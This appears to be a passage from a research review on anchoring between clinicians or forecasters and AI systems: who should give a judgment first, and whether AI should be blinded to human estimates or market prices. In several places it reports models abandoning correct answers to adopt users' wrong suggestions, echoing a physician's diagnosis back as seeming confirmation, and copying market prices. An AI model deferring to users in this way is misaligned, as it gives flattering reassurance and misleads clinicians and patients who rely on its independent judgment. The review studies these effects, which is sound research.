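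People are suggestible too, so a fair comparison has to give people and models the same cases. *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, by Nadkarni and Omar, describes a study in which 47 clinicians and medical students and 22 models chose the most probable of four diagnoses. Half of the clinicians' cases included a detail that pointed to a less likely disease, and the models saw every case both with and without such a detail. In one case, a young man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days, which most probably means a respiratory infection. The added detail that he returned from Nigeria a week ago suggests malaria.

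| | Chose the less likely disease, without the detail | Chose it with the detail | Accuracy without the detail | Accuracy with the detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians and students | 2.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| All models | 1.4% | 84.9% | 90.9% | 12.4% |
| Three strongest models | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |

The models were more accurate than the clinicians on cases without the detail, but much less accurate than the clinicians on cases with it. Even GPT-5.5, the most resistant model, chose the less likely disease in 53.6% of those cases.

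However, the comparison covers only 21 groups of cases. On those, the detail made the three strongest models choose the less likely disease 59 percentage points more often, but on the full set of 100 groups the increase was 28 points. No clinicians answered the other 79 groups, so the gap between people and models might be much smaller there. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning.

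Blinding would leave the detail in, and should, because it is a true fact about the patient rather than somebody's opinion. A careful doctor would test a feverish traveller from Nigeria for malaria even while expecting an ordinary infection. The study therefore shows that models can give one vivid fact too much weight, but it does not show whether they defer to a colleague's mistaken diagnosis more than people do.

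### Warnings in the prompt

Warning the model is the easiest alternative to blinding, but the results are mostly disappointing. Zhou and colleagues told three models that the added medical context might be false, outdated, irrelevant or misleading. Although this warning described exactly what was being tested, it reduced the share of correct answers that the models abandoned by only 10 to 14 percentage points. Zuo and colleagues tried three instructions, including one to identify bias in what the patient said, and got small and inconsistent improvements. In the radiology test that RSNA describes, two kinds of warning each restored only part of the lost accuracy.

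Some warnings made models less accurate. When Jeong and colleagues told models to verify the user's reasoning first, four of the ten did worse. Yesil Science attributes this to limited reasoning ability, which it says leads a model to use the extra steps to justify the user's mistake.

More reasoning didn't reliably help stronger models resist false statements either. In *MedMisBench*, raising the reasoning setting of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved its accuracy on clean questions from 71.0% to 77.6%, but the share of correct answers it abandoned after a false statement rose from 37.5% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 became slightly more resistant with more reasoning.

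The most successful warning in these studies came from Nadkarni and Omar. They told models to prioritize common causes and to give little weight to vivid details, such as travel or animal exposure, unless those details materially changed the probabilities. With the warning, the three strongest models' accuracy when the detail was present rose from 44.7% to 68.5% across all 100 groups of cases. But the researchers had removed or revised every case in which the detail made the rarer disease the most probable one, so the test couldn't measure how many real cases of malaria the warning would cause a model to miss.

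*Cancer-Myth*, a test built around cancer patients' questions, did measure that kind of drawback. Precautionary prompts helped models catch more false assumptions, but also led them to object wrongly to 41% of questions that contained none. A doctor who kept receiving unfounded objections would soon learn to ignore valid ones too.

Warnings are more useful against false evidence, which blinding can't remove. Web search can also help with false evidence. On the hardest questions in *MedMisBench*, it cut the share of correct answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned from 81.5% to 16.1%. But a search can expose an invented guideline much more easily than a doctor's mistaken suspicion about a particular patient. Removing a false conclusion is simpler than asking the model to disregard it. Asking also failed when Everett and colleagues told their system to work independently.

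### Planted mistakes and sincere ones

These experiments measure what happens when a suggestion is wrong, but not how often real users are wrong. The small DeepSeek model got 47% of the questions right alone, 13% after a wrong assertion, and more than 88% after a correct one. By the break-even calculation used earlier, suggestions would improve its accuracy if they were right more than about 45% of the time. A test with only wrong suggestions would not show this benefit, and would give a perfect score to a model that ignored every suggestion.

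Ignoring people's suggestions can make a model less accurate. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell by 4.2 points when Zhu and colleagues gave it correct answers attributed to a medical student. Models can also make some use of good advice. When *ROUNDS* described five clinicians' opinions, accuracy rose with the number who supported the correct diagnosis, even when the majority view stayed the same.

Planted mistakes may also differ from the ones people make. Jeong and colleagues found that models adopted a user's wrong answer 78% of the time when it was a common, tempting error and 39% of the time when it was less plausible. Doctors' sincere mistakes are usually plausible, so tests that plant arbitrary wrong answers may understate how much doctors' mistakes influence models.

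Other features of the tests probably exaggerate the harm. Many count how often a model abandons a correct answer. In practice, doctors tend to make mistakes on confusing cases. The model might have been wrong on those cases anyway, and then a bad suggestion would not reduce its accuracy.

Simulated users are not very realistic either. Manoranjan and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patients used more medical vocabulary and gave more detail than ordinary people would. Collections of real questions avoid this problem. *MedRedFlag* (2026) gathered more than 1,100 questions from patients with sincere misconceptions, and models often accepted those misconceptions. The closest equivalent for doctors' mistakes is the set of real notes that Lopez and colleagues used, which covers only six patients.

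## Trials in which clinicians and AI take turns going first

Tests on models alone don't measure whether a doctor would reject a bad answer or be misled by it. Everett and colleagues, whose system received diagnoses that doctors had pasted in, also measured how well the doctors did when they went first and when the AI went first.

Seventy US physicians each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physician listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two graders marked every answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

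The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the AI and could read its analysis before answering. The 43 in the AI-second group answered first, using conventional sources such as medical reference sites. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its analysis and decided whether to revise. The trial also used their first answers to measure how physicians perform without AI.

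| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI-second | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The score covers the whole of the reasoning, so 85% does not mean that 85% of the final diagnoses were correct.

Both AI groups clearly did better than physicians without AI, but the AI-first group's three-point lead over the AI-second group could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 1.7-point advantage for AI-second to a 7.6-point advantage for AI-first. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that order doesn't matter.

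The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. These parts carry only four of the 19 points, but they are the ones that would affect a patient. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was one of several secondary comparisons and the statistical test treated cases as independent, although most physicians contributed several.

Physicians who answered first often changed their answers after reading the AI's analysis. Their score on those four points rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. In eight cases it rose from zero to full marks. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so part of the improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time.

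Everett, Bunning and colleagues first released these results in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), concluding that a system customized for collaboration can meaningfully improve diagnostic accuracy. The 2026 version in *npj Digital Medicine* reports the same scores but calls the findings exploratory, partly because the physicians read prepared cases and did not have to question or examine patients. It also compares the trial with an earlier one in which physicians using an ordinary version of GPT-4 on the same cases did not improve significantly. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to the customized system. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one, so experience may explain some of the difference.

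If AI-first really is better for final diagnoses, there are two plausible reasons. The AI's list may have been more useful because the AI formed it without the physician's suspicions. Or the physicians may have followed the AI more closely because they read its list first, which would raise their scores because the AI scored higher than they did alone. The first reason favours blinding, but following the AI more closely would be a disadvantage if the AI were less accurate. To separate the two, the trial would have needed a group that answered first and kept its answers from the AI. A few physicians in the AI-second group did this by mistake when they pasted in only the case, but there were too few to compare.

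### What the overlap between the lists shows

The evidence that the AI lost its independence comes from an analysis the researchers added afterwards because the person running the sessions had noticed the pattern in the transcripts. They randomly selected 29 consultations from each group and compared the AI's lists with the three diagnoses that AI-second physicians had written before consulting it. For the AI-first group, those diagnoses came from a different physician who had read the same case.

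All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared on the AI's list in 14 of the 29 AI-second consultations, but in only 1 of the 29 AI-first consultations. All of the physician's next steps appeared on the AI's list in 15 and 7 consultations, respectively. The AI suggested seven next steps but only five diagnoses, so its next steps had more chances to match the physician's by coincidence.

A gap of 14 to 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 58 consultations covered only two of the six patients. The AI might borrow much less or much more on other cases.

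Counting only complete matches also exaggerates the change. If each of the three diagnoses had the same, independent chance of appearing on the AI's list, a complete match in 3% of consultations would mean that each diagnosis appeared about a third of the time, and a complete match in 48% would mean that each appeared nearly four-fifths of the time. That increase is large, but much less than sixteenfold.

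The way diagnoses were matched may also have exaggerated the gap. GPT-4o judged whether a diagnosis on one list was equivalent to one on the other. It might miss a match if the AI reached the same diagnosis as the physician independently but used a different name for it. That is less likely when the AI has read the physician's list, because it can repeat the exact wording.

Overlap isn't necessarily harmful, since the AI should list the physician's three diagnoses if they are good ones. The likely drawback is fewer new ideas. A list of five that includes all three of the physician's diagnoses has room for only two others, whereas 28 of the 29 AI-first lists contained at least three diagnoses that the comparison physician had not named. Everett and colleagues did not check whether the missing ideas would have helped, but Lopez and colleagues addressed that question in their larger simulation.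 The AI-second physicians still improved after reading lists that partly repeated their own diagnoses, so an AI influenced by the physician's judgment can still be useful, though perhaps less so than a blinded one.

### Doctors who follow a wrong answer

When the AI goes first, the main risk is that the doctor anchors on its advice. Wrong advice can mislead even doctors who have learned to expect mistakes.

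*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues in Lahore. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. One case was a woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened through the day and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a disorder that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. In an error planted by the researchers, the AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited a test result that was not in the case. Physicians given such errors in three of the six suggestions scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given only accurate ones.

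Bihorac also describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues of 457 US clinicians who assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used did little to help.

These two studies show that wrong advice does damage, but neither compared having the AI go first with having the human go first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research that did. Both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. The effect was particularly strong in physicians when a language model's explanation came first. Digital Health Insights, covering what appears to be the same research, reports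 that explanations of wrong recommendations often made participants more confident in the wrong answer, although trained clinicians were harder to persuade than laypeople.

A person's answer with AI shows little about its influence unless one knows what they would have said without it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, obtained both answers from 28 pathology experts. The experts looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells in each were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, they estimated again with an AI's figure on the screen. On average, the second estimate came close to the midpoint between the expert's first estimate and the AI's:

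estimate with AI ≈ 0.55 × (own earlier estimate) + 0.44 × (AI's estimate) + a constant

Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect, but giving the AI that much weight is not necessarily a mistake. If two estimates are independent and equally accurate, the best way to combine them is to take their midpoint. The experts' estimates also became more accurate with the AI's help. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

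The evidence of harm comes from estimates near a threshold. A common method of sequencing tumour DNA needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. An expert whose first estimate was 20% and who then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically move to about 30%, crossing the threshold. Experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. By this measure the AI's influence did slightly more harm than good, even though it reduced the average error.

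Those 38 switches from a correct to an incorrect judgment produced the study's 7% figure for *automation bias*, a tendency to accept a computer's output too readily. The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, so the share of correct judgments that the experts overturned must be higher. But some experts would have made such a switch without AI, because people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. No group repeated the task unaided, so the study can't show how many of the 38 switches the AI caused.

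Time pressure increased the AI's influence. When the experts had only ten seconds per image, the weight they gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight they gave their own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. They replaced correct answers with wrong ones as often as they did without time pressure, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

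### Committing to an answer first

An obvious remedy is to make people record a provisional answer before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside the X-ray. The other eight gave provisional answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's assessment. The AI analysed only the image, so it was blind to the radiologists' judgments. In this report's terms, the group of eight worked AI-second with the judgment hidden.

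The screen showed a percentage for each finding and added a red triangle if the AI's confidence was 60% or more.

| | AI shown with the X-ray | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Reported a finding that the AI did not flag | 7% | 8% |
| Reported a finding with AI confidence of 60–65% | 48% | 40% |
| Reported a finding with AI confidence of 55–59% | 20% | 25% |
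| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |

*On findings where the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

The two rows on either side of the 60% mark best show the red triangle's effect. An AI confidence of 59% carries nearly the same information as one of 60%, but only 60% produced a triangle. Among radiologists who saw the AI from the start, the share who reported the finding was 28 percentage points higher in the row above the mark than in the row below it. In the other group, who had made nearly all their decisions before seeing any triangles, the difference was 15 points. Those 15 points must mostly reflect the X-rays themselves, so the triangle accounts for about 13 of the 28.

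Committing first reduced this influence, but it also made the radiologists reluctant to change their answers. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's assessment, and revised about 5% of the answers it contradicted. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion.

Neither group was clearly more accurate overall, at 91% for radiologists who saw the AI immediately and 90% for those who committed first. Overall accuracy is a poor measure, since only 7% of the possible findings were present and a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%. The last two rows of the table are more useful. Radiologists who saw the AI immediately were about 2 points more accurate when the AI was right and about 4 points less accurate when it was wrong. On those figures, committing first improves accuracy only if the AI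 is right less than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right about 94% of the time. The estimates are rough, because with so few radiologists the 4-point difference could be due to chance.

The AI's flags had less influence on findings that needed urgent care, where the two groups reported almost the same share of flagged findings (67% and 65%). For other findings, the shares were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison after seeing their results, but it suggests that people may look harder for themselves when mistakes would matter most.

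People who commit to an answer can still be willing to change it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear disease from images and then saw an AI's diagnosis. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of the 499 assessments where it differed from their own. Across all 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's diagnosis. They also abandoned 46 correct diagnoses, but the AI had disagreed with only 13 of those.

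These clinicians had good reason to defer to the AI, since they were right 96% of the time when they accepted its diagnosis and only 32% when they rejected it. They also had one main diagnosis to reconsider for each image, whereas the veterinary radiologists had to recheck a list of 33 findings. The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues, who also revised often, received a written critique of their answers and had to decide explicitly whether to keep them. So how people respond to a disagreement seems to depend at least as much on the AI's quality and the design of the reveal step as on whether they committed first.

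An independent judgment should be most valuable when the AI is unreliable. Bihorac describes an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues (2026) in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became progressively less accurate. Recording their own judgment first did not improve the physicians' overall accuracy. This is discouraging for the practice of committing first, although benefits in some cases could have been offset by harms in others. In the veterinary study, committing first seemed to help when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right.

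Going first might still be worthwhile if it helped doctors keep their skills. In a study of Chinese medical students by Fan and colleagues, which Bihorac also describes, one group could get answers from an AI, a second used an AI that prompted them for their reasoning and gave no answers, and a third had no AI. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, 14.4% of the first group, 24.6% of the second and 9% of the third solved a difficult case. The students without AI did worst, so practice without help is apparently not enough. But the test was a single case, and the analysis left out about a fifth of the students.

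### Finding one's own diagnosis on the list

The AI's influence on the doctor and the doctor's influence on the AI can reinforce each other. In three online experiments reported in 2022, family physicians in England read a short patient description, named a diagnosis and rated how certain they were. Some then saw a list of possible diagnoses from a fictional decision aid. The researchers expected the list to make physicians doubt their first diagnosis, but it did not consistently do so.

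In the second experiment, 248 physicians could request up to seven more facts about each patient, chosen to favour no particular diagnosis. The list of 12 diagnoses included the most likely one, which was usually the physician's own. Physicians who had seen the list rated these neutral facts about 0.4 points more supportive of their diagnosis, on a ten-point scale, than physicians who had not. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suspected that physicians were using the list to confirm their diagnosis, so in the third experiment they removed the most likely diagnosis and showed the shorter list to new physicians.

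Physicians' odds of changing their diagnosis were about twice as high when the list omitted it as when the list included it. Physicians who found their own diagnosis on the list also tended to become more certain and request less information, but those differences could have been due to chance. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning physicians to lists at random, and neither list clearly changed how often physicians revised their diagnoses compared with no list at all. The clearest pattern in all three experiments was that physicians who were more certain at the start changed their diagnoses less often.

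In these experiments, the physician's diagnosis was on the list because it was the most likely explanation, so some reassurance was justified. An AI that echoes its user would give the same reassurance to a physician who is confidently wrong, who might then stop looking for the facts that would reveal the mistake.

This makes it risky to have the AI go second and show it the physician's judgment. The physician has already committed to an answer, which may make it harder to give up, and then receives what looks like outside confirmation. Warning physicians about AI errors would not help much, because an echoed diagnosis doesn't look like an error to the physician who suggested it.

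### What the order of work can fix

When the AI goes first, its judgment is independent of the doctor's, but it can influence what the doctor thinks. This order also leaves no record of what the doctor would have thought alone, so if the doctor agrees with the AI, nobody, including the doctor, can tell whether they reached the same conclusion independently or deferred. Rosbach and colleagues needed an extra session, at least two weeks before the AI-assisted one, to record unaided judgments.

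When the AI goes second, the human's judgment is independent of the AI's, but it can influence the AI unless the procedure hides it. Whose independence matters more depends on the system. If the AI is much more accurate than its users, as in the ear study, deferring to it does little harm and letting it go first is a reasonable choice. If its mistakes are ones a doctor would normally catch, the doctor's independence matters more.

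Hiding a clinician's initial judgment from an AI that goes second doesn't ensure that the clinician will use the AI's independent opinion. The veterinary radiologists kept about 95% of the answers that the AI contradicted, even though it was more accurate than they were and hadn't seen their answers.

None of these trials compared an AI that saw the clinician's initial judgment with one that didn't. Everett and colleagues compared AI-first with AI-second when the AI was shown the judgment, while Fogliato and colleagues used an AI that never received it. A trial that made the missing comparison would be simple to run. All the physicians would answer first, then half would give the AI the case with their answers and half would give it the case alone, and the researchers would compare the final diagnoses.

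## AI forecasters shown the crowd's estimate

Forecasting researchers have run a version of the comparison missing from the clinical trials. They gave the same AI the same questions with and without a human judgment. Forecasting suits this test because the judgment is a single number, such as a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by June, and the outcome eventually becomes known. But the judgment usually comes from a crowd rather than one person, and the tests end before anyone uses the AI's forecast to make a decision.

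The crowd's number often comes from a *prediction market*, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens. A price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. Traders who think the price is too low can profit by buying, which pushes it up. The price therefore comes to reflect what many people know. Some platforms use play money, and others, such as Metaculus, collect people's forecasts and publish a summary.

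Researchers usually grade forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

### Revising a forecast and averaging two

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of GPT-4 and Claude 2, both now long superseded. The test used 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024, such as whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 by the end of the year. Each model first made its own forecast. The researchers then told it the median forecast of the human participants and invited it to revise. They reminded it that a single forecaster rarely beats a crowd but that crowds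 are sometimes wrong.

| Brier score | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own forecast | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Model's forecast after seeing the human median | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Simple average of the model's own forecast and the human median | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Both models improved, and they revised more when their initial forecasts were further from the crowd's. But a simple average did slightly better than the models' revisions. The difference was statistically significant for both models, but the comparison was exploratory and the test counted three runs of each question as separate evidence.

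The average could only be calculated because each model had recorded a forecast before seeing the median, which is a reason to withhold the human estimate until the AI has given its first answer. The comparison leaves out the human median's own score, so it doesn't show that the models added anything to the crowd's estimate. Neither model could search the web, so the median may also have helped by reflecting news the models had missed.

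### The same models with and without the price

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides much more data. Every two weeks it releases questions about future events. Half come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the rest from datasets such as economic statistics. For a market question, the *freeze value* is the crowd's estimate on the day the organizers compile the questions, ten days before forecasts are due. The organizers run their own baseline models with and without the freeze value.

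*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most accurate models in the first round had all seen the "freeze values", which on market questions are the crowd's estimates. With otherwise identical instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.107 on market questions when it saw these values and 0.133 when it didn't (lower is better). On dataset questions, where the freeze value is a recent statistic, it scored 0.138 either way. Part of the gain on market questions came from the scoring method. Until a question was settled, the benchmark graded forecasts against the crowd's latest estimate, which rewarded agreement with the crowd.

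An August 2026 analysis avoids that problem by using only settled questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, compared 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts from 30 runs of the baseline models. It reports results on the benchmark's index:

index = 100 × (1 − √B)

B is the average Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty. The adjustment subtracts the market's Brier score on each question and adds back the market's average over all questions, so that forecasters who answered different questions can be compared. A perfect forecaster would get 100, and one who always said 50% would get 50.

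| Forecast | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Baseline models shown the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The freeze value, submitted unchanged | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Median of the superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi, the leading AI system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

*Superforecasters* are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The last column converts each index back to a Brier score.

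Without the market price, the baseline models did barely better than always forecasting 50%. Seeing the price improved their forecasts in 29 of the 30 runs, but they still scored worse than the price itself. So a person who knew the price would have become less accurate by adopting a model's forecast, whether or not the model had seen the price.

### Why resemblance doesn't prove copying

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger concluded in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that several models were simply copying the market prices in their prompts. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point.

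The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because about half of ForecastBench's market questions have nearly certain answers, with prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Any competent forecaster would give an estimate close to the price on those questions, even without seeing it. The exact matches are better evidence that GPT-4.5 used the price, but it might have weighed the price against other evidence and concluded that the price was right. People do this too. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

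It is even harder to tell how systems entered by outside teams reach their forecasts, because the teams don't publish their prompts. Dominus found that one anonymous entry came within half a point of the market price on 67% of questions. That system might have used the freeze value, looked up a newer price, or reached a similar number from the news.

The paired runs are more informative because they differ only in whether the model sees the price. They show that seeing the price caused the improvement, but they can't show whether a model copied the price or reasoned its way toward it. For someone who already has the price, that distinction matters less than whether the model's forecast adds any information beyond the price.

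### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi also became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the comparison, objecting that the human forecasts dated from a single exercise in July 2024 and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. The first objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warned that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The second is only half right, because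 in the nine-day exercise that Karger and colleagues describe, the superforecasters could see and discuss one another's forecasts from about the halfway point.

Good Judgment's other objection, which matters more for blinding, is that nobody had established whether the leading systems were forecasting independently or reworking market prices. Entrants may use any tools they like, so a high rank doesn't show how well a system would do if blinded to those prices. Good Judgment cites, for example, a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system did as well as the market at predicting US interest-rate decisions. The system's output for one forecast included the explanation that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers."

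The superforecasters also had the freeze values, so the ranking compares how much each side improved on a price that both could see. Dominus compared the accuracy of 527 entries with that of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Of these entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after correction for the number of tests. This was a demanding standard because the market price was ten days newer than the one in the prompts.

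Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, and each clearly beat it if tested alone. Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the organizers recruited for their past records. But the institute singled out Cassi because it topped the same leaderboard, so luck may account for part of its lead.

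### Less accurate than the market but still useful

Averaging a market's forecasts with those of a less accurate AI can improve on the market's forecasts. Suppose a market prices 200 events at 50% each. An AI blinded to those prices gives 100 of the events a 90% chance, and 65 of them happen. It gives the other 100 a 10% chance, and 35 of them happen. The market's Brier score is 0.25 and the AI's is 0.29, where lower is better. The AI scores worse because it was overconfident, but it did distinguish likelier events from less likely ones, so averaging the two forecasts (to get 70% or 30%) gives a score of 0.23.

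If the AI had seen the price and copied it, its score would have improved from 0.29 to 0.25, which would count as progress on a leaderboard. But its forecast would no longer have helped anyone who already knew the price.

Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a company that develops forecasting systems, tries to measure that lost contribution directly. It first fits a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the market price alone, then a second one that uses both the price and the AI's forecast. The AI's contribution is the average improvement:

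gain = (1/N) × Σ [ln q(price and forecast) − ln q(price)]

N is the number of questions, and q is the probability that each statistical model assigned to what happened. The gain is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Adding a useless forecast still makes the second model fit its own data slightly better, by about 1/(2N) on average, so the researchers subtract that amount. With 40 questions, this correction is 0.0125 nats, about ten times the final gain they report for AI models.

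That gain was 0.0012 nats, averaged over 25 rounds of ForecastBench's baseline models between July 2024 and May 2026. If the price alone gave the actual outcome a probability of 50%, a gain of this size would raise it to about 50.06%. Newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters added 0.091 nats in the one round with human data, enough to raise 50% to almost 55%. On a shared set of 56 questions, the superforecasters still added 0.084 nats, while the models added nothing.

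The preprint also compares 46 pairs of model configurations that differ only in whether the prompt included the price. Seeing the price moved forecasts closer to it and improved their Brier scores in all 17 model families. Before the correction, the forecasts added 0.0008 nats of information beyond the price when the models didn't see it and 0.0028 when they did, both close to zero. Blinding these models would therefore have preserved almost no independent information.

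The superforecasters' lead may be somewhat exaggerated. Vaticinus Research gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on its 56 questions from that round, while Dominus gives it 0.100 on 57, using the price on the due date. The most likely explanation is that the preprint used the older freeze value. If so, part of the superforecasters' lead came from having ten more days of news. They would still have added something, since their median scored 0.083 against 0.100 for the newer price.

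Many of the baseline models can't look up recent news, which seems to explain only part of why they add so little. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models about 254 questions from the play-money market Manifold, without showing them prices or letting them search. The models were substantially less accurate than the market even when Douven used the market's price from each model's training cutoff, the date when its knowledge ends.

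### A system that searches the news

The best evidence that an AI can add information to a market price comes from a more elaborate system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater and described in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025). Several AI agents search the news independently and each produces a forecast. Another agent investigates their disagreements, and a final statistical step moves the combined forecast further from 50%.

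The researchers tested the effects of news and prices separately on 76 ForecastBench market questions. When they withheld the price, they also blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets so that the system couldn't look it up.

| | Price withheld | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| Without news search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| With news search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The market price alone scored 0.096. Without news, the AI was less accurate than the market price even when shown that price, like the baseline models in Dominus's analysis. With news, the blinded system was more accurate than the price, and showing it the price improved its forecasts further. The sample is small, but the results suggest that evidence-gathering determines whether a blinded forecast is worth having.

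The table doesn't settle whether a system this good should see the price, because it omits the fairest alternative, which is to average the blinded forecast with the price outside the AI. In Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, averaging outside the AI did better than letting the model revise its own forecast. Alur and colleagues did combine the price with the version of the system that had already seen it. This scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system's own 0.075, so the price held little information that the system hadn't already used.

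A harder test used 322 markets on politics, economics and technology, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded. The system made forecasts at five dates in each market's life. It scored 0.126 and the market scored 0.111, where lower is better. The researchers then found that the weighted average that best predicted the outcomes gave the AI a weight of 0.33 and the market 0.67. This average scored 0.106 on questions left out of the fitting. As in the example with 200 events, the AI was less accurate than the market, but combining the two was more accurate than using the market alone.

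The report doesn't specify whether the system could see prices in this test. The combination beat the market either way, so the forecasts contained information that the price lacked. But if the system had seen the price, its forecasts already included some of the market's opinion, and the AI's own contribution should have received less than a third of the weight. The result would also provide little evidence about blinding.

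There are two other reasons for caution. First, five forecasts about the same market aren't five independent pieces of evidence. Second, the events had already happened, so a search could return news of the outcome, and the AI would then seem to add information that the market price didn't reflect. The researchers estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked information. On ForecastBench, assuming the worst about the affected questions changed the system's score by less than 1%. However, combining the AI with the market improved the market's score by only about 4%, so even a small leak could account for part of the gain.

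A smaller test in August 2025 avoided the leaks and the doubt about prices. It used markets that were still open, withheld their prices and blocked the main market websites. On the 64 markets that had closed by August 26, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The report doesn't calculate a score for the average of the blinded forecasts and the market prices, but it would have been 0.106 or better, because the Brier score of a midpoint is never worse than the average of the two forecasts' scores. On these 64 markets, at least, someone who already had the price would have forecast better by averaging it with the blinded AI's forecast.

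This is compatible with the near-zero result for baseline models, which had far less access to evidence. Vaticinus Research also found that outside teams' entries that used research tools added 0.0040 nats, compared with 0.0012 for the baseline models, but that advantage nearly disappears when the best round is excluded. The preprint therefore treats it as a hypothesis that research adds more than a bigger model does. That caution seems right, although the Bridgewater system's results make the hypothesis more plausible.

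### When to withhold the estimate

An AI whose forecast will be used by itself should normally be shown a good market price, because this made the AI more accurate in all the comparisons above. Even when shown the price, a baseline model is a poor choice, because the price alone is a better forecast.

If someone will combine the AI's forecast with the price, an AI that has its own evidence should forecast before seeing the price. Blinding an AI that has no evidence of its own makes its forecast worse without adding information. Users can find out which kind they have by recording blinded forecasts on a few hundred questions and, once the outcomes are known, checking whether those forecasts improve on the price.

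Blinding an AI forecaster to a market price can be difficult, because a system that searches the web may find the price or a news article that quotes it. The Bridgewater team had to block websites for this reason. A person's unpublished initial judgment is easier to hide, because the AI normally learns it only if somebody types it in.

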